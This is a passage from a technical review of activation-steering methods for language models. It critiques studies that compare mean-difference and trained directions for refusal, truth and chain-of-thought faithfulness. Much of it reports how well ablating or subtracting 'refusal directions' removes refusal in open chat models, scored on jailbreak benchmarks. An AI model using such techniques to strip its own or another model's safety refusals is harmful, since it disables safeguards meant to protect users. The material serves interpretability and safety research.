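A refined direction is worth the extra work only if it disturbs unrelated behaviour less than Δμ does, or changes the intended behaviour more. There is fairly good evidence that refined directions have fewer side effects, but most of it concerns refusal. The evidence that they change the intended behaviour more depends heavily on how each study tuned its baseline.

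### Side effects of ablation

Wollschläger and colleagues ablated both kinds of refusal direction in seven chat models and scored the edited models on TruthfulQA. In earlier work, this was the only benchmark on which scores clearly fell when researchers ablated a mean-difference refusal direction. The last column gives the share of the lost points that refinement recovered.

| Model | No edit | Mean difference ablated | Refined direction ablated | Loss recovered |
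|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the mean difference lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points and ablating the refined direction lowered it by 4.4, so refinement avoided 47% of the loss. The share avoided averaged 40% over the seven models, and the average loss fell from 5.6 points to 3.1. The 0.3-point improvement in Qwen 2.5 3B is weak evidence by itself, since TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. But ablating the refined direction lowered the score less in all seven models. If the two directions were equally harmful to ablate and the models were independent, the chance of that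 result would be 1 in 128.

Ablating either direction suppressed refusal about equally well, with an average score of 72 out of 100 on the main test set, so the smaller loss did not come from a weaker intervention.

Refinement helped less on the other benchmarks, where neither direction did much damage. Across the seven models, MMLU scores rose or fell by an average of 1.1 points with the mean difference and 0.3 with the refined direction. The corresponding averages were 0.7 and 0.4 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 0.9 points with both directions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

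Some of the loss on TruthfulQA may be a direct result of weakening refusal rather than a side effect. The benchmark includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model may answer more cautiously when its refusal behaviour is intact. TruthfulQA would be even less suitable for measuring the side effects of intervening on a truth direction, because it tests something close to the target concept.

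#### What the retention weight trades away

All the refined directions in the table were trained with a retention weight of 1. Qwen 2.5 3B, which had the smallest recovery at 10%, is also the model in which side effects kept falling up to a weight of 4. Above that, as described earlier, the direction lost much of its effect. Several of the weights beat the mean difference on both side effects and effectiveness, so refinement can probably recover more than 10% in this model. A researcher who picks the weight by its benchmark scores needs other benchmarks for the final comparison.

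A retention loss also lets the researcher choose from more layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token produced a mean difference that reliably induced refusal and stayed below the limit on KL divergence. Training with this loss can reduce a direction's side effects at layers where the mean difference exceeds that limit.

#### The truth directions

Yu and colleagues ablated their trained truth directions and measured the resulting KL divergence on 200 Alpaca instructions. It averaged 0.026 nats in a 7B Qwen model, 0.031 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.038 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.045 in Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that the directions are highly specific to truth.

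The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The retention loss had trained the directions to have low divergence on Alpaca instructions, so testing them on more Alpaca instructions mainly confirms that the training worked. Yu and colleagues also discarded any result with divergence above 0.1 and chose test prompts unlikely to raise factual disputes.

They give no divergence for the mean difference either, so we can't tell whether refining the truth direction reduced side effects. A useful comparison would ablate each direction, check that both ablations change the "Yes" or "No" answers equally, and then measure the divergence on text unlike the retention set.

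### Strength of the intended effect

For single directions, refinement hardly increased the intended effect. Wollschläger and colleagues tested how well each direction suppressed refusal on three sets of prompts. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the seven models, with the mean difference first and the refined direction second.

| Test set | Direction ablated | Direction subtracted |
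|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 72.1 / 71.9 | 65.9 / 69.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 75.6 / 75.3 | 72.6 / 72.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 66.2 / 65.3 | 63.2 / 64.4 |

Under ablation, the mean difference did slightly better than the refined direction on all three test sets. When the direction was instead subtracted at one layer, refinement gained 4 points on the first test set but only 0.2 and 1.2 on the others. The main results include only the 4-point gain, which looks much less impressive beside the other two.

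Adding the refined direction induced refusal slightly more often than adding the mean difference did in most of the models. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues varied how strongly they added each direction and compared refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. At every strength, the refined direction's trade-off between the two was at least as good as the mean difference's.

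The set-up may have held the refined directions back, because it tied them to the layer, length and target texts of Δμ.

Refinement may have almost no room to improve on the mean difference for truth. Yu and colleagues report that single directions flipped 98.6% of answers in Qwen2.5-3B and 100% in four other models. They label these directions as mean differences in their table, but in the text they describe training a vector for the same purpose. The mean difference already flips nearly every answer if the table is right, but if the text is right, the study contains no comparison of strength. Either way, the study provides no evidence that refinement makes a truth direction stronger.

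### Trained vectors on AxBench

Trained vectors have a much larger advantage on AxBench, where the task is to work a concept into an open-ended response. The table breaks down the earlier average scores by model and layer. The results for BiPO, cross-entropy and RePS come from Wu and colleagues, who developed RePS, and those for CDAS come from Bao and colleagues.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
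|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| CDAS, strength of 1 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.238 | 0.120 |
| CDAS, tuned strength | 0.631 | 0.608 | 0.992 | 0.518 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

On average, RePS scored three times as high as the mean difference. BiPO beat the mean difference in only one of the four settings. Even the best trained vectors scored lower than prompting, except for RePS at layer 10 of the smaller model. On the newer Gemma-3-27B, RePS scored 1.27 and prompting 1.55 on a smaller set of concepts, but Wu and colleagues did not test the mean difference on that model.

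#### How much of the gap is tuning

In CDAS, tuning the strength raised the average score by 0.54, more than the gap of 0.48 between RePS and the mean difference. Comparing two methods' scores therefore gives very little evidence about their directions if only one method has a tuned strength.

The best strength also varies widely between models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) used ranges from an earlier paper, searching strengths of 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B, and found that the best value also depended on the method. Mean-difference steering often improved as the strength rose, so a researcher who left the strength at a default of 1 would underrate the method.

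AxBench tuned the strength of the mean difference for each concept, so an untuned strength can't explain the advantage of RePS. Other parts of the comparison were less even. Wu and colleagues copied the mean difference's scores from the original benchmark, but tried 72 training configurations for each combination of objective and intervention in the 2B and 9B models.

Wu and colleagues also gave the preference losses better data. In the original benchmark, responses with a concept and responses without it answered different instructions, so Δμ picked up accidental differences in topic. They added an ordinary response to every instruction that already had a response with the concept. Recomputing Δμ from these matched pairs might have improved it with almost no extra work, but they did not do this.

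The choice of layer may also matter. Robertson and colleagues argue that benchmarks that use the same one or two layers for every concept can make a direction look poor when the problem is the search. They tested mean-difference vectors for 20 concepts in three models, using 50 trials per search to choose among all the layers and nine strengths. On average, a search came within 5% of its eventual best result after 13.7 trials, or after 8.2 when they used the agreement between pair differences to narrow down the layers.

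The search over layers and strengths didn't include trained vectors, so these results don't show whether a well-placed mean difference would match RePS. For some concepts it probably wouldn't. When the direction of the difference between the two classes varied from question to question, the mean difference tended to score lower, even at the best layer and strength. Gradient descent also has to find a single vector for all the questions, but it can weight them by their effect on the output.

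#### Stronger steering with more damage

The refusal experiments of Bao and colleagues did measure damage to unrelated tasks. RePS scored 80 out of 100 for suppressing refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16 for the mean difference, but it also lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 27 points and, as mentioned earlier, its MMLU score by 36. The mean difference left both scores almost unchanged. CDAS scored 91 for suppression and changed the TruthfulQA score by less than a point.

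The mean difference's clean record is less impressive because it had so little effect. Its score of 16 is also puzzling, since ablating a mean-difference direction in the similar Llama 3 8B scored about 80 in Wollschläger and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different interventions and judges, so part of the gap in strength may come from how Bao and colleagues applied the vector.

Across the three models Bao and colleagues tested, CDAS had the lowest KL divergence, at 3.7 to 4.7, followed by the mean difference at 5.8 to 11.3 and RePS at 7.5 to 13.8. These values are about a hundred times larger than those for the truth directions, so only the order of the methods is informative. The RePS results show that training that rewards only the intended effect can produce a higher divergence than the mean difference does.

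#### When no vector works

Training may also fail to find any useful vector. *ChainSearch* tested a 3-million-parameter model that solves puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target, backtracking when it gets stuck. By the end of a solution, linear probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the answer would be right.

Steering with this information did not help. On 256 new puzzles, adding mean-difference vectors at selected attention heads corrected five wrong answers but made four right ones wrong. Vectors trained to raise the probability of a correct answer corrected five and made three wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

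The training objective may be part of the problem. Training raised the probability of a given answer with the preceding text held fixed, whereas solving a new puzzle requires a long series of good moves. But it is also possible that no fixed vector can improve the search, because the right move differs at every step.

### Whether refinement finds the same direction

Training from a random vector usually produces a direction far from the mean difference, Δμ. Yu and colleagues trained sets of two to five truth directions in Gemma-2-9B and compared the first direction of each set with Δμ. The cosine similarities were 0.12 to 0.23, or angles of 77 to 83 degrees. Two random directions in that model would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but greater than chance.

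#### The study of chain-of-thought faithfulness

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared trained vectors with mean differences more directly in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C. Models sometimes follow such a cue without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so the researchers tried to steer them to mention it.

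They built four vectors for each setting:

- A contrastive vector is the mean difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not, both written by the model.
- A synthetic vector is the same difference computed from template sentences.
- A cue-specific trained vector comes from gradient descent on the probability of text that mentions the cue.
- A generic trained vector comes from gradient descent on one fixed text, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem. The text names no cue.

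Nguyen and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B on questions from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks). Each test used 129 to 165 questions. They scaled every vector to a length of 5 and added it at each generated token.

Steering had little effect on the two smaller models. In Gemma-3 12B with the professor cue, the contrastive vector raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 0.26 on MMLU, 0.10 on BBH and 0.06 on GPQA. On MMLU, where steering worked best, all four vectors raised the share by 0.24 to 0.28.

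The contrastive vector also made hidden influence rarer there. Among answers that chose the cued option, the share that did not mention the cue fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The model chose the cued option about as often as before (0.35 against 0.32), so steering did not simply draw more attention to the cue. Accuracy fell by 0.07.

The vectors themselves were very different. The table gives their cosine similarities for the professor cue on GPQA.

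| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two mean differences | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| The two trained vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| A mean difference and a trained vector | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

No trained vector had a cosine similarity above 0.04 with either mean difference, which is about what random directions would give. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction.

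However, the similar effects of +0.24 to +0.28 are for MMLU, while the low cosines are for GPQA, where the contrastive vector's effect of +0.06 was too small to distinguish from zero. The vectors that worked well on MMLU may also be almost perpendicular, but the study does not give their cosines.

### Why different vectors can have the same effect

The simplest explanation for why two dissimilar vectors have the same effect is that both act through one mechanism. Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of an activation with g = (1, 1). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the activation raises the dot product by 1, although the two vectors are at right angles. With thousands of dimensions, many very different vectors can produce the same change. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that the model has two separate mechanisms or that one of the vectors is wrong.

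*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on five traits in two models. Adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector, or computing the vector by another method, left the behaviour essentially the same. The paper concludes that behaviour alone can't show that a vector represents a concept. This applies to the mean difference, Δμ, as well as to trained vectors, although Δμ at least has a known relation to the labelled examples.

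The trained vector may instead trigger the target text without affecting the concept. For example, the generic vector in the faithfulness study may make the model write that it should consider the hints. After writing that sentence, the model would naturally go on to mention the professor. The vector would then work like a short prompt. To test this, a researcher could block the target sentence during generation and check whether the model still mentions the professor.

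For truth, the corresponding shortcut is to push the model towards the word "Yes". One of Yu and colleagues' results hints at this shortcut. In a Qwen model, the first direction in one set had a cosine similarity of −0.16 with the mean difference, Δμ. Adding that direction lowers a false statement's truth score along Δμ, even though the direction was trained to make the model answer "Yes". The reversed question described earlier would test whether the direction is this shortcut.

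A third possible explanation for the faithfulness results is that the effect hardly depends on the vector. On MMLU, steering had nearly the same effect at lengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 (+0.28, +0.26 and +0.28). Vectors from one dataset also worked about as well on another as that dataset's own vectors. For example, the BBH vector worked about as well on MMLU as the MMLU vector, although the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.04.

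The push may also have been extremely small. By Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, a vector of length 5 is about 1/8,000 as long as a typical activation near the middle of Gemma-3-12B. Activations at layer 10, where the MMLU steering took place, may be shorter.

Random disturbance alone would not explain the MMLU result, because 29% of answers gained a mention of the cue and only 3% lost one. But a difference between all the steered runs and the unsteered ones could produce a one-sided change. Nguyen and colleagues report no test with random vectors. If random vectors of the same length also raised the rate by about 0.26, we could not infer anything about the four methods' directions from the agreement between them. Without that test, the study is only weak evidence that training finds an alternative route to the same behaviour.

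### What refinement costs

Refinement requires a modest amount of extra computation. On Wollschläger and colleagues' dataset, computing Δμ takes about 2,400 runs of the model, one for each prompt in the two classes. Training the refined direction took at most about 3,600 edited runs, one for each prompt and loss. Each edited run also requires a backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as the run itself when the weights are frozen.

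Refinement takes a few times as much computation as the mean difference and also requires generating about 3,600 short target and reference texts. It needs more memory too, because the backward pass uses activations from many layers. Yu and colleagues used a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

The larger drawback of training is the extra choices it involves. Wu and colleagues tried 72 configurations for the smaller models and 168 for the 12B and 27B models. They ran this search on a small development set rather than for every concept, but a researcher with a new model or task may have to repeat it.

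Robertson and colleagues add that trained vectors are harder to interpret. Anyone can see which examples contributed most to Δμ. A trained vector also depends on the targets, the losses and every layer the gradient passes through.

### When refinement is worth it

Refinement makes the most sense when the mean difference has the intended effect but does too much damage elsewhere. The TruthfulQA results are the best evidence for this, since the refined directions recovered an average of 40% of the loss without weakening the intervention. The retention set should contain the kinds of text that matter to the researcher, and the final test should use kinds of text that are not in the retention set.

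Training a direction is also worth trying when Δμ remains too weak after a proper search over layers and strengths. The AxBench results suggest that training can help a lot with open-ended concepts, but the search should come first because it takes less work and the trained direction will need a good layer anyway. Recomputing Δμ from better-matched pairs takes even less work. If training produces a stronger vector, the researcher should compare it with Δμ at the same level of side effects, since much of RePS's gain in strength on refusal came with severe damage.

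So far, there is little reason to refine a direction for the truth of simple statements. The mean difference, Δμ, may already flip almost every answer, and nobody has shown that a trained direction does so with fewer side effects. A researcher should refine a truth direction only if the side effects of using Δμ exceed a limit set in advance, and should keep the refined direction only if it passes the reversed-question test.

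Refinement is a poor way to find out how a model represents truth, because many unrelated vectors may produce the target output. The plain mean difference is better for this.

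## Searching for several directions and testing their independence

In Gemma-2-9B, the first trained truth direction in each set lay 77 to 83 degrees from Δμ, yet the sets still flipped nearly every answer. If vectors this different can have the same effect, there may be many more of them. Wollschläger and colleagues search for them by training several directions together, keeping them at right angles to each other, and requiring their mixtures to work too. They call the resulting region a concept cone. They developed the method on refusal, and Yu and colleagues applied it to truth. Repeated training runs from new random starts could also find more directions, but they may return near-copies of one vector, and they don't test the directions in between.

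### What a cone contains

Take k vectors b₁, …, bₖ, each of length 1 and all at right angles to each other (an orthonormal basis). The cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ zero or positive

except the zero vector. With k = 1 this is a single direction, with k = 2 a quarter of a plane, and with k = 3 a region shaped like the corner of a room. In general the cone covers 1/2ᵏ of the directions in the space its vectors span, so a five-dimensional cone covers 1 in 32.

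Negative coefficients would allow the vectors' effects to cancel. Suppose adding a vector δ raises the log-odds of "Yes" by g·δ, with g = (1, 1), and the basis vectors are b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). Adding either basis vector raises the log-odds by 1, and adding the even mixture (0.71, 0.71) raises them by 1.41. Adding (0.71, −0.71) leaves them unchanged, and adding −b₁ lowers them by 1. Ablating r or −r gives the same result because r appears twice in h − r(r·h), so for ablation only the relative signs of the coefficients matter.

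### Training the basis

The procedure extends the training loop for a single direction:

1. Start from k random vectors.
2. Compute the combined addition, ablation and retention loss for each basis vector, and average the results.
3. Draw random mixtures from the cone, compute the same loss for each, and average those results too.
4. Add the two averages and take a gradient step on all the basis vectors.
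5. Restore the right angles, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

Step 5 uses Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. It rescales b₁ to length 1, subtracts from b₂ its component along b₁ and rescales the rest, then does the same for b₃ using both b₁ and b₂, and so on. If a gradient step leaves b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0.3, 0.9), the subtraction changes b₂ to (0, 0.9) and the rescaling changes it to (0, 1). Without this step, all k vectors could drift towards the direction with the lowest loss, and the cone would shrink to a line.

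The loss on mixtures is needed because later layers are nonlinear, so two vectors that work separately may fail when combined. The loss on the basis vectors covers the edges of the cone, which random mixtures almost never hit. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the edges tend to fail first, and that adding this loss made training more stable and improved the weakest directions.

#### Sampling mixtures evenly

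Drawing a mixture by picking random shares that add up to 1, then rescaling the vector to length 1, oversamples directions near the edges of the cone. In two dimensions, the points (λ, 1 − λ) lie on a straight line that passes closest to the origin in the middle of the cone. A short piece of the line covers a wider angle in the middle than near the ends, so after rescaling, directions near an edge come up twice as often as those in the middle. The ratio in k dimensions is k to the power k/2, which is 56 for a five-dimensional cone.

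Wollschläger and colleagues therefore sample all directions in the cone with equal probability. One way to do this is to draw k numbers from a normal distribution, drop their minus signs, and divide the resulting vector by its length.

To test their finished truth cones, Yu and colleagues drew 64 sets of coefficients from a uniform distribution and rescaled the mixtures. If they drew each coefficient separately between 0 and 1, the samples favor the middle of the cone, which in five dimensions comes up 56 times as often as the edges. The edges fail first, so averaging over these samples would make a cone look better than it is.

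### Results for truth

The table gives the average percentage of answers that switched, by model and number of dimensions. Yu and colleagues define this percentage as the share of statements the model answered correctly before ablation but gets wrong afterwards.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
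| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models still switched at least 91% of their answers at every cone size, and Qwen2.5-7B switched all of them. In Gemma-2-2B, the score fell from 100% with one or two dimensions to 27% with five. No cone in the table scores higher than the single direction for the same model, although Yu and colleagues write that more dimensions generally improve the response to the intervention. The average over the five models fell from 99.7% to 77.9%.

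The results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that the scores partly measure how well training went. Its two-dimensional cone scored 45% and its four-dimensional cone 79%. But a four-dimensional cone is made up of two-dimensional cones, each with a mixture of b₁ and b₂ as one edge and a mixture of b₃ and b₄ as the other. Some of these must score about as well as the whole, so the model very probably contains a two-dimensional cone far better than the one training found. Repeated training runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

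For refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but as the number of dimensions grew, the weakest mixtures failed sooner in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions. But their smallest Qwen model has 1,536 dimensions, far more than five vectors at right angles need, so the size of the space can't be the whole explanation.

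The averages also don't measure how well each truth vector works alone. Nearly every random mixture contains some of b₁, so a high average doesn't show that b₄ or b₅ would switch answers without it. Reporting separate scores for each basis vector and for the worst mixture would settle this.

#### Failures on sentiment and toxicity

Yu and colleagues also tried the method on sentiment, using 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, and found no meaningful cone. The failure is notable because sentiment is a standard example of a linearly represented concept, and Sadeghi and Becker steered it successfully with Δμ. Perhaps sentiment depends on only one direction, or perhaps the losses, which suit a fixed "Yes" or "No", don't work well for film reviews.

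The failure on toxicity is less informative because training needed target texts from a working direction, and neither candidate worked. Ablating the mean difference changed how the model declined to write toxic text, but it still declined. Ablating the other candidate, a difference between the activations of two models, made the output unintelligible.

### Whether the extra truth axes are new structure

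To find out whether the cones contain anything that Δμ doesn't capture, Yu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Δμ and each basis vector. In Gemma-2-9B, only b₁ overlapped with Δμ. Across cones of two to five dimensions, the ten cosine similarities for the other vectors were all smaller than 10⁻⁸, and typically a few times 10⁻⁹. They conclude that the mean difference captures one aspect of truth and that the remaining axes encode additional structure, perhaps certainty or knowledge of particular domains.

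Some step in the procedure probably forced these vectors to be orthogonal to Δμ, because their cosine similarities with it are far too small to be a discovery about the model. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. The chance that one such pair falls within 10⁻⁸ of zero is about 1 in 2 million, and all ten pairs here did. Values near 10⁻⁹ are what 32-bit arithmetic leaves when the exact answer is zero.

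The paper describes no such step. Its training method, like the original one for refusal, makes the basis vectors orthogonal only to each other. But Wollschläger and colleagues forced a direction to be orthogonal to the mean difference in a separate experiment, so the training method could have included the same constraint for every vector except b₁.

The zeros could also come from a change of axes after training. In any space spanned by several vectors, the first axis can be set along the projection of Δμ onto that space. All the other axes are then exactly orthogonal to Δμ, whatever the space contains. This rotation would also change which mixtures are non-negative, so the rotated vectors would no longer be the edges of the trained cone.

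Yu and colleagues promise to release their code, which would show why the similarities are near zero. They also give similar figures for a model labelled "Qwen-2.5-9B", a size missing from their list of models. Until someone resolves these points, the near-zero similarities are no evidence that the model stores extra facets of truth at right angles to Δμ. Even if a constraint produced them, the results still show that vectors with no component along Δμ can belong to a cone that switches answers.

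### Directions that steer but cannot detect

An exactly orthogonal direction makes a useless probe on the data behind Δμ. The gap between its average scores for true and false statements is

r·μ₁ − r·μ₀ = r·Δμ = 0

so both classes have the same average. As the result on concept erasure showed, no threshold or rescaling can then turn the score into a linear predictor that beats a constant guess by cross-entropy. If the scores in both classes follow the same normal distribution, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. It can differ from 0.5 only if the scores are distributed differently around their shared average.

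A direction orthogonal to Δμ, the difference between the class averages, may still steer the model. In the two-dimensional example used throughout, Δμ = (2, 0), so r = (0, 1) is such a direction. Adding r raises a later layer's truth readout by 1 if the readout direction is β = (1, 1), and lowers it by 1 if β = (1, −1). The worst-case theorem allows both readouts because it guarantees the sign of the effect only for Δμ. A researcher can therefore find a steering direction like r by testing or training on outputs, but never by comparing the class averages.

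r can still help another probe, just as the second coordinate helped the Fisher discriminant by cancelling the effect of the city's fame. A direction orthogonal to Δμ at one layer can also detect truth at another layer or on another topic, where the class averages differ along another vector.

#### What ablation does in this case

Ablating r at the layer where it is orthogonal to Δμ leaves the gap between the class averages unchanged:

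Δμ − r(r·Δμ) = Δμ

This makes the switched answers in the truth experiments harder to interpret. Ablation did not turn "Yes" into "No" by closing that gap, but it may have pushed the model towards "No" regardless of the statement, because, as explained earlier, zero need not be a neutral value for the component. Yu and colleagues applied ablation to true statements, so a model that answered "No" to everything would get a perfect score.

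Ablation also acts at every layer, and r is not necessarily orthogonal to the difference between true and false statements at the other layers, so ablating r may remove information about truth there. The two checks described earlier can help distinguish these explanations. One sets the component along r to its average instead of zero, and the other measures how well the log-odds of "Yes" still separate true statements from false ones.

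### Why right angles do not make directions independent

If r and v are at right angles, ablating v leaves the component along r untouched at that moment:

r·(h − v(v·h)) = r·h

The next layer, however, computes its output from the whole activation. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along r and 2 along v, and the next layer adds the v component to the r component. The component along r becomes 3. If v is ablated first, there is nothing to add, and the component along r stays at 1.

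Whether two directions are orthogonal also depends on the units used to measure activations. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the first entry is measured in units ten times smaller, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The network still computes the same outputs if the later weights are adjusted to match. This is another case of the problem Yao and colleagues raised about probes and steering vectors.

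Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether orthogonal directions interact. They trained a refusal direction constrained to be orthogonal to the mean difference, then ablated each of the two in turn. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the direction they had not ablated. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, so the two were not independent although they were orthogonal.

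### Representational independence

They therefore propose a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating one does not change how strongly the activations express the other, at any of the layers considered. Let h be the ordinary activation at a layer, and let h₍ᵥ₎ and h₍ᵣ₎ be the activations at the same layer when v or r is ablated throughout the run. The criterion requires

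cos(h, r) = cos(h₍ᵥ₎, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₍ᵣ₎, v)

To search for a direction r that is independent of a known direction v, they add a fourth term to the training loss:

L_ind = average over layers of [cos(h, r) − cos(h₍ᵥ₎, r)]² + [cos(h, v) − cos(h₍ᵣ₎, v)]²

For truth, v could be Δμ, and h would come from true statements. To find a third direction, the researcher would sum this term over the two directions already found.

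Wollschläger and colleagues give the term a weight of 200 because squared changes in cosine similarity are small. If ablation changes each similarity by 0.05, the term is 0.005 and adds 1 to the total loss after weighting. They apply the term only to the first 90% of layers. Two directions that affect the same answer must eventually change the same output, so enforcing independence near the output restricts training too much.

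With this term, they found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the mean difference and of each other. Each had a clearly larger effect than a random vector, though each new direction had a weaker effect than the last. Results varied a lot between training runs, so they trained several candidates for each direction and selected among them. Ablating several of the directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, but combining mean differences from different layers brought no improvement. They conclude that refusal depends on several distinct mechanisms.

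Representational independence shows only that the directions don't affect each other over the layers tested. They may still feed into one shared mechanism. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of the components along b₁ and b₂, and no earlier layer mixes them. Ablating b₁ leaves the component along b₂ unchanged, so the pair passes the test almost perfectly, even though both directions act through the same sum. Ablating both has a larger effect than ablating either one. Training every direction on the same target texts makes a shared mechanism more likely.

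### How one target can have several working vectors

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that vectors should not be counted as separate mechanisms just because each one works. They froze a model and trained a set of vectors, added at several layers, to reproduce the reasoning gains that another copy had made through reinforcement learning. They then trained further sets, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and tested each set alone. On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth.

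It would be easy to infer that the improvement has at least eight separate components. Cai and colleagues show why this doesn't follow, using a case with exactly one target. Suppose the ideal edit is always t = (1, 0), and the cost of using v instead is

(v − t)ᵀG(v − t), with G = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

G describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction, like the matrix F in the discussion of the retention loss. With no edit, the cost is 2. The best vector is t itself, with a cost of 0. A second vector at right angles to it must have the form (0, s), which costs

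2 − 2s + s²

The loss is smallest at s = 1, where it equals 1. So (0, 1) achieves half of the possible improvement even though it is orthogonal to the only target.

This matrix corresponds to a model that computes x + y and x from an activation (x, y). The target raises both by 1. Moving by 1 along the second axis raises x + y by 1 but leaves x unchanged, so it makes only one of the two changes. If the output were equally sensitive in all directions, with G a multiple of the identity matrix, the loss would be proportional to 1 + s². The best second vector would then be zero, and only the first would work.

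The measurements described earlier showed that real models are far more sensitive in some directions than in others. We can therefore expect to find several orthogonal vectors with the same effect even when the model has only one mechanism. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* describes the limiting case, where some directions have no effect at all. If J is the matrix that turns a small push into changes in the word scores, two vectors v and v′ have identical effects whenever J(v′ − v) = 0. For activations with d dimensions and a J of rank q, the vectors equivalent to v fill a space of d − q dimensions.

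#### A cone from a single readout

By the same reasoning, a model with a single truth readout can have a whole cone of directions that flip its answer. Suppose the answer depends only on one dot product, g·h, and adding a vector of the chosen length along g moves it m times as far as needed to flip the answer. If k orthonormal vectors are spaced evenly around g, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with g. Pushing along any one of them at the same length moves the dot product m/√k times as far as needed, which is enough as long as k is no larger than m². Every non-negative mixture of these vectors is at least as close to g in direction as they are, so every direction in the cone flips the answer at that length. For example, a push 2.3 times stronger than necessary is enough for a five-dimensional cone.

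This simplified model predicts that a cone will be weakest at its edges, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed. It also predicts that cones can have more dimensions under addition than under ablation. If the activation's relevant component lies along g, ablating one basis vector removes only 1/k of it, whereas adding that vector has 1/√k of the full effect. High-dimensional refusal cones did remain more effective under addition. The published results therefore don't require separate mechanisms, although separate mechanisms could also produce both patterns.

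A better reason to expect more than one useful direction is that the best direction for a concept can change with the context. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that most strongly promoted a concept's words in each of many texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal from one text to another. In later layers they were more alike, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. A direction from one text kept only 10–40% of its alignment with the concept's words when used in another. Different vectors in a truth cone might therefore work on different statements.

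A researcher can test whether orthogonal basis vectors act through different mechanisms by recording which statements each vector flips on its own, at a strength where none of them flips every statement. The researcher can also add each vector separately and compare the changes in activations several layers later. If those changes are nearly parallel, the vectors probably act through the same mechanism. If the changes point in clearly different directions, and the vectors also differ consistently in which new statements they flip, that is much better evidence that the model handles truth in several ways.

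## Checking whether a direction can be relied on

Most of the results so far come from one sample of examples, one style of prompt and one version of a model. Anyone deciding whether to accept a direction needs to know whether other examples or another random seed would produce the same one, whether it works on other kinds of text, whether it works on each input or only on average, and whether it still works after the model is trained further.

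### A new sample or a new seed

The basic test is to recompute the direction from different examples and take the cosine similarity of the results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* did this for mean differences on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, the study compared a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations with vectors from smaller random samples. In most sets, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

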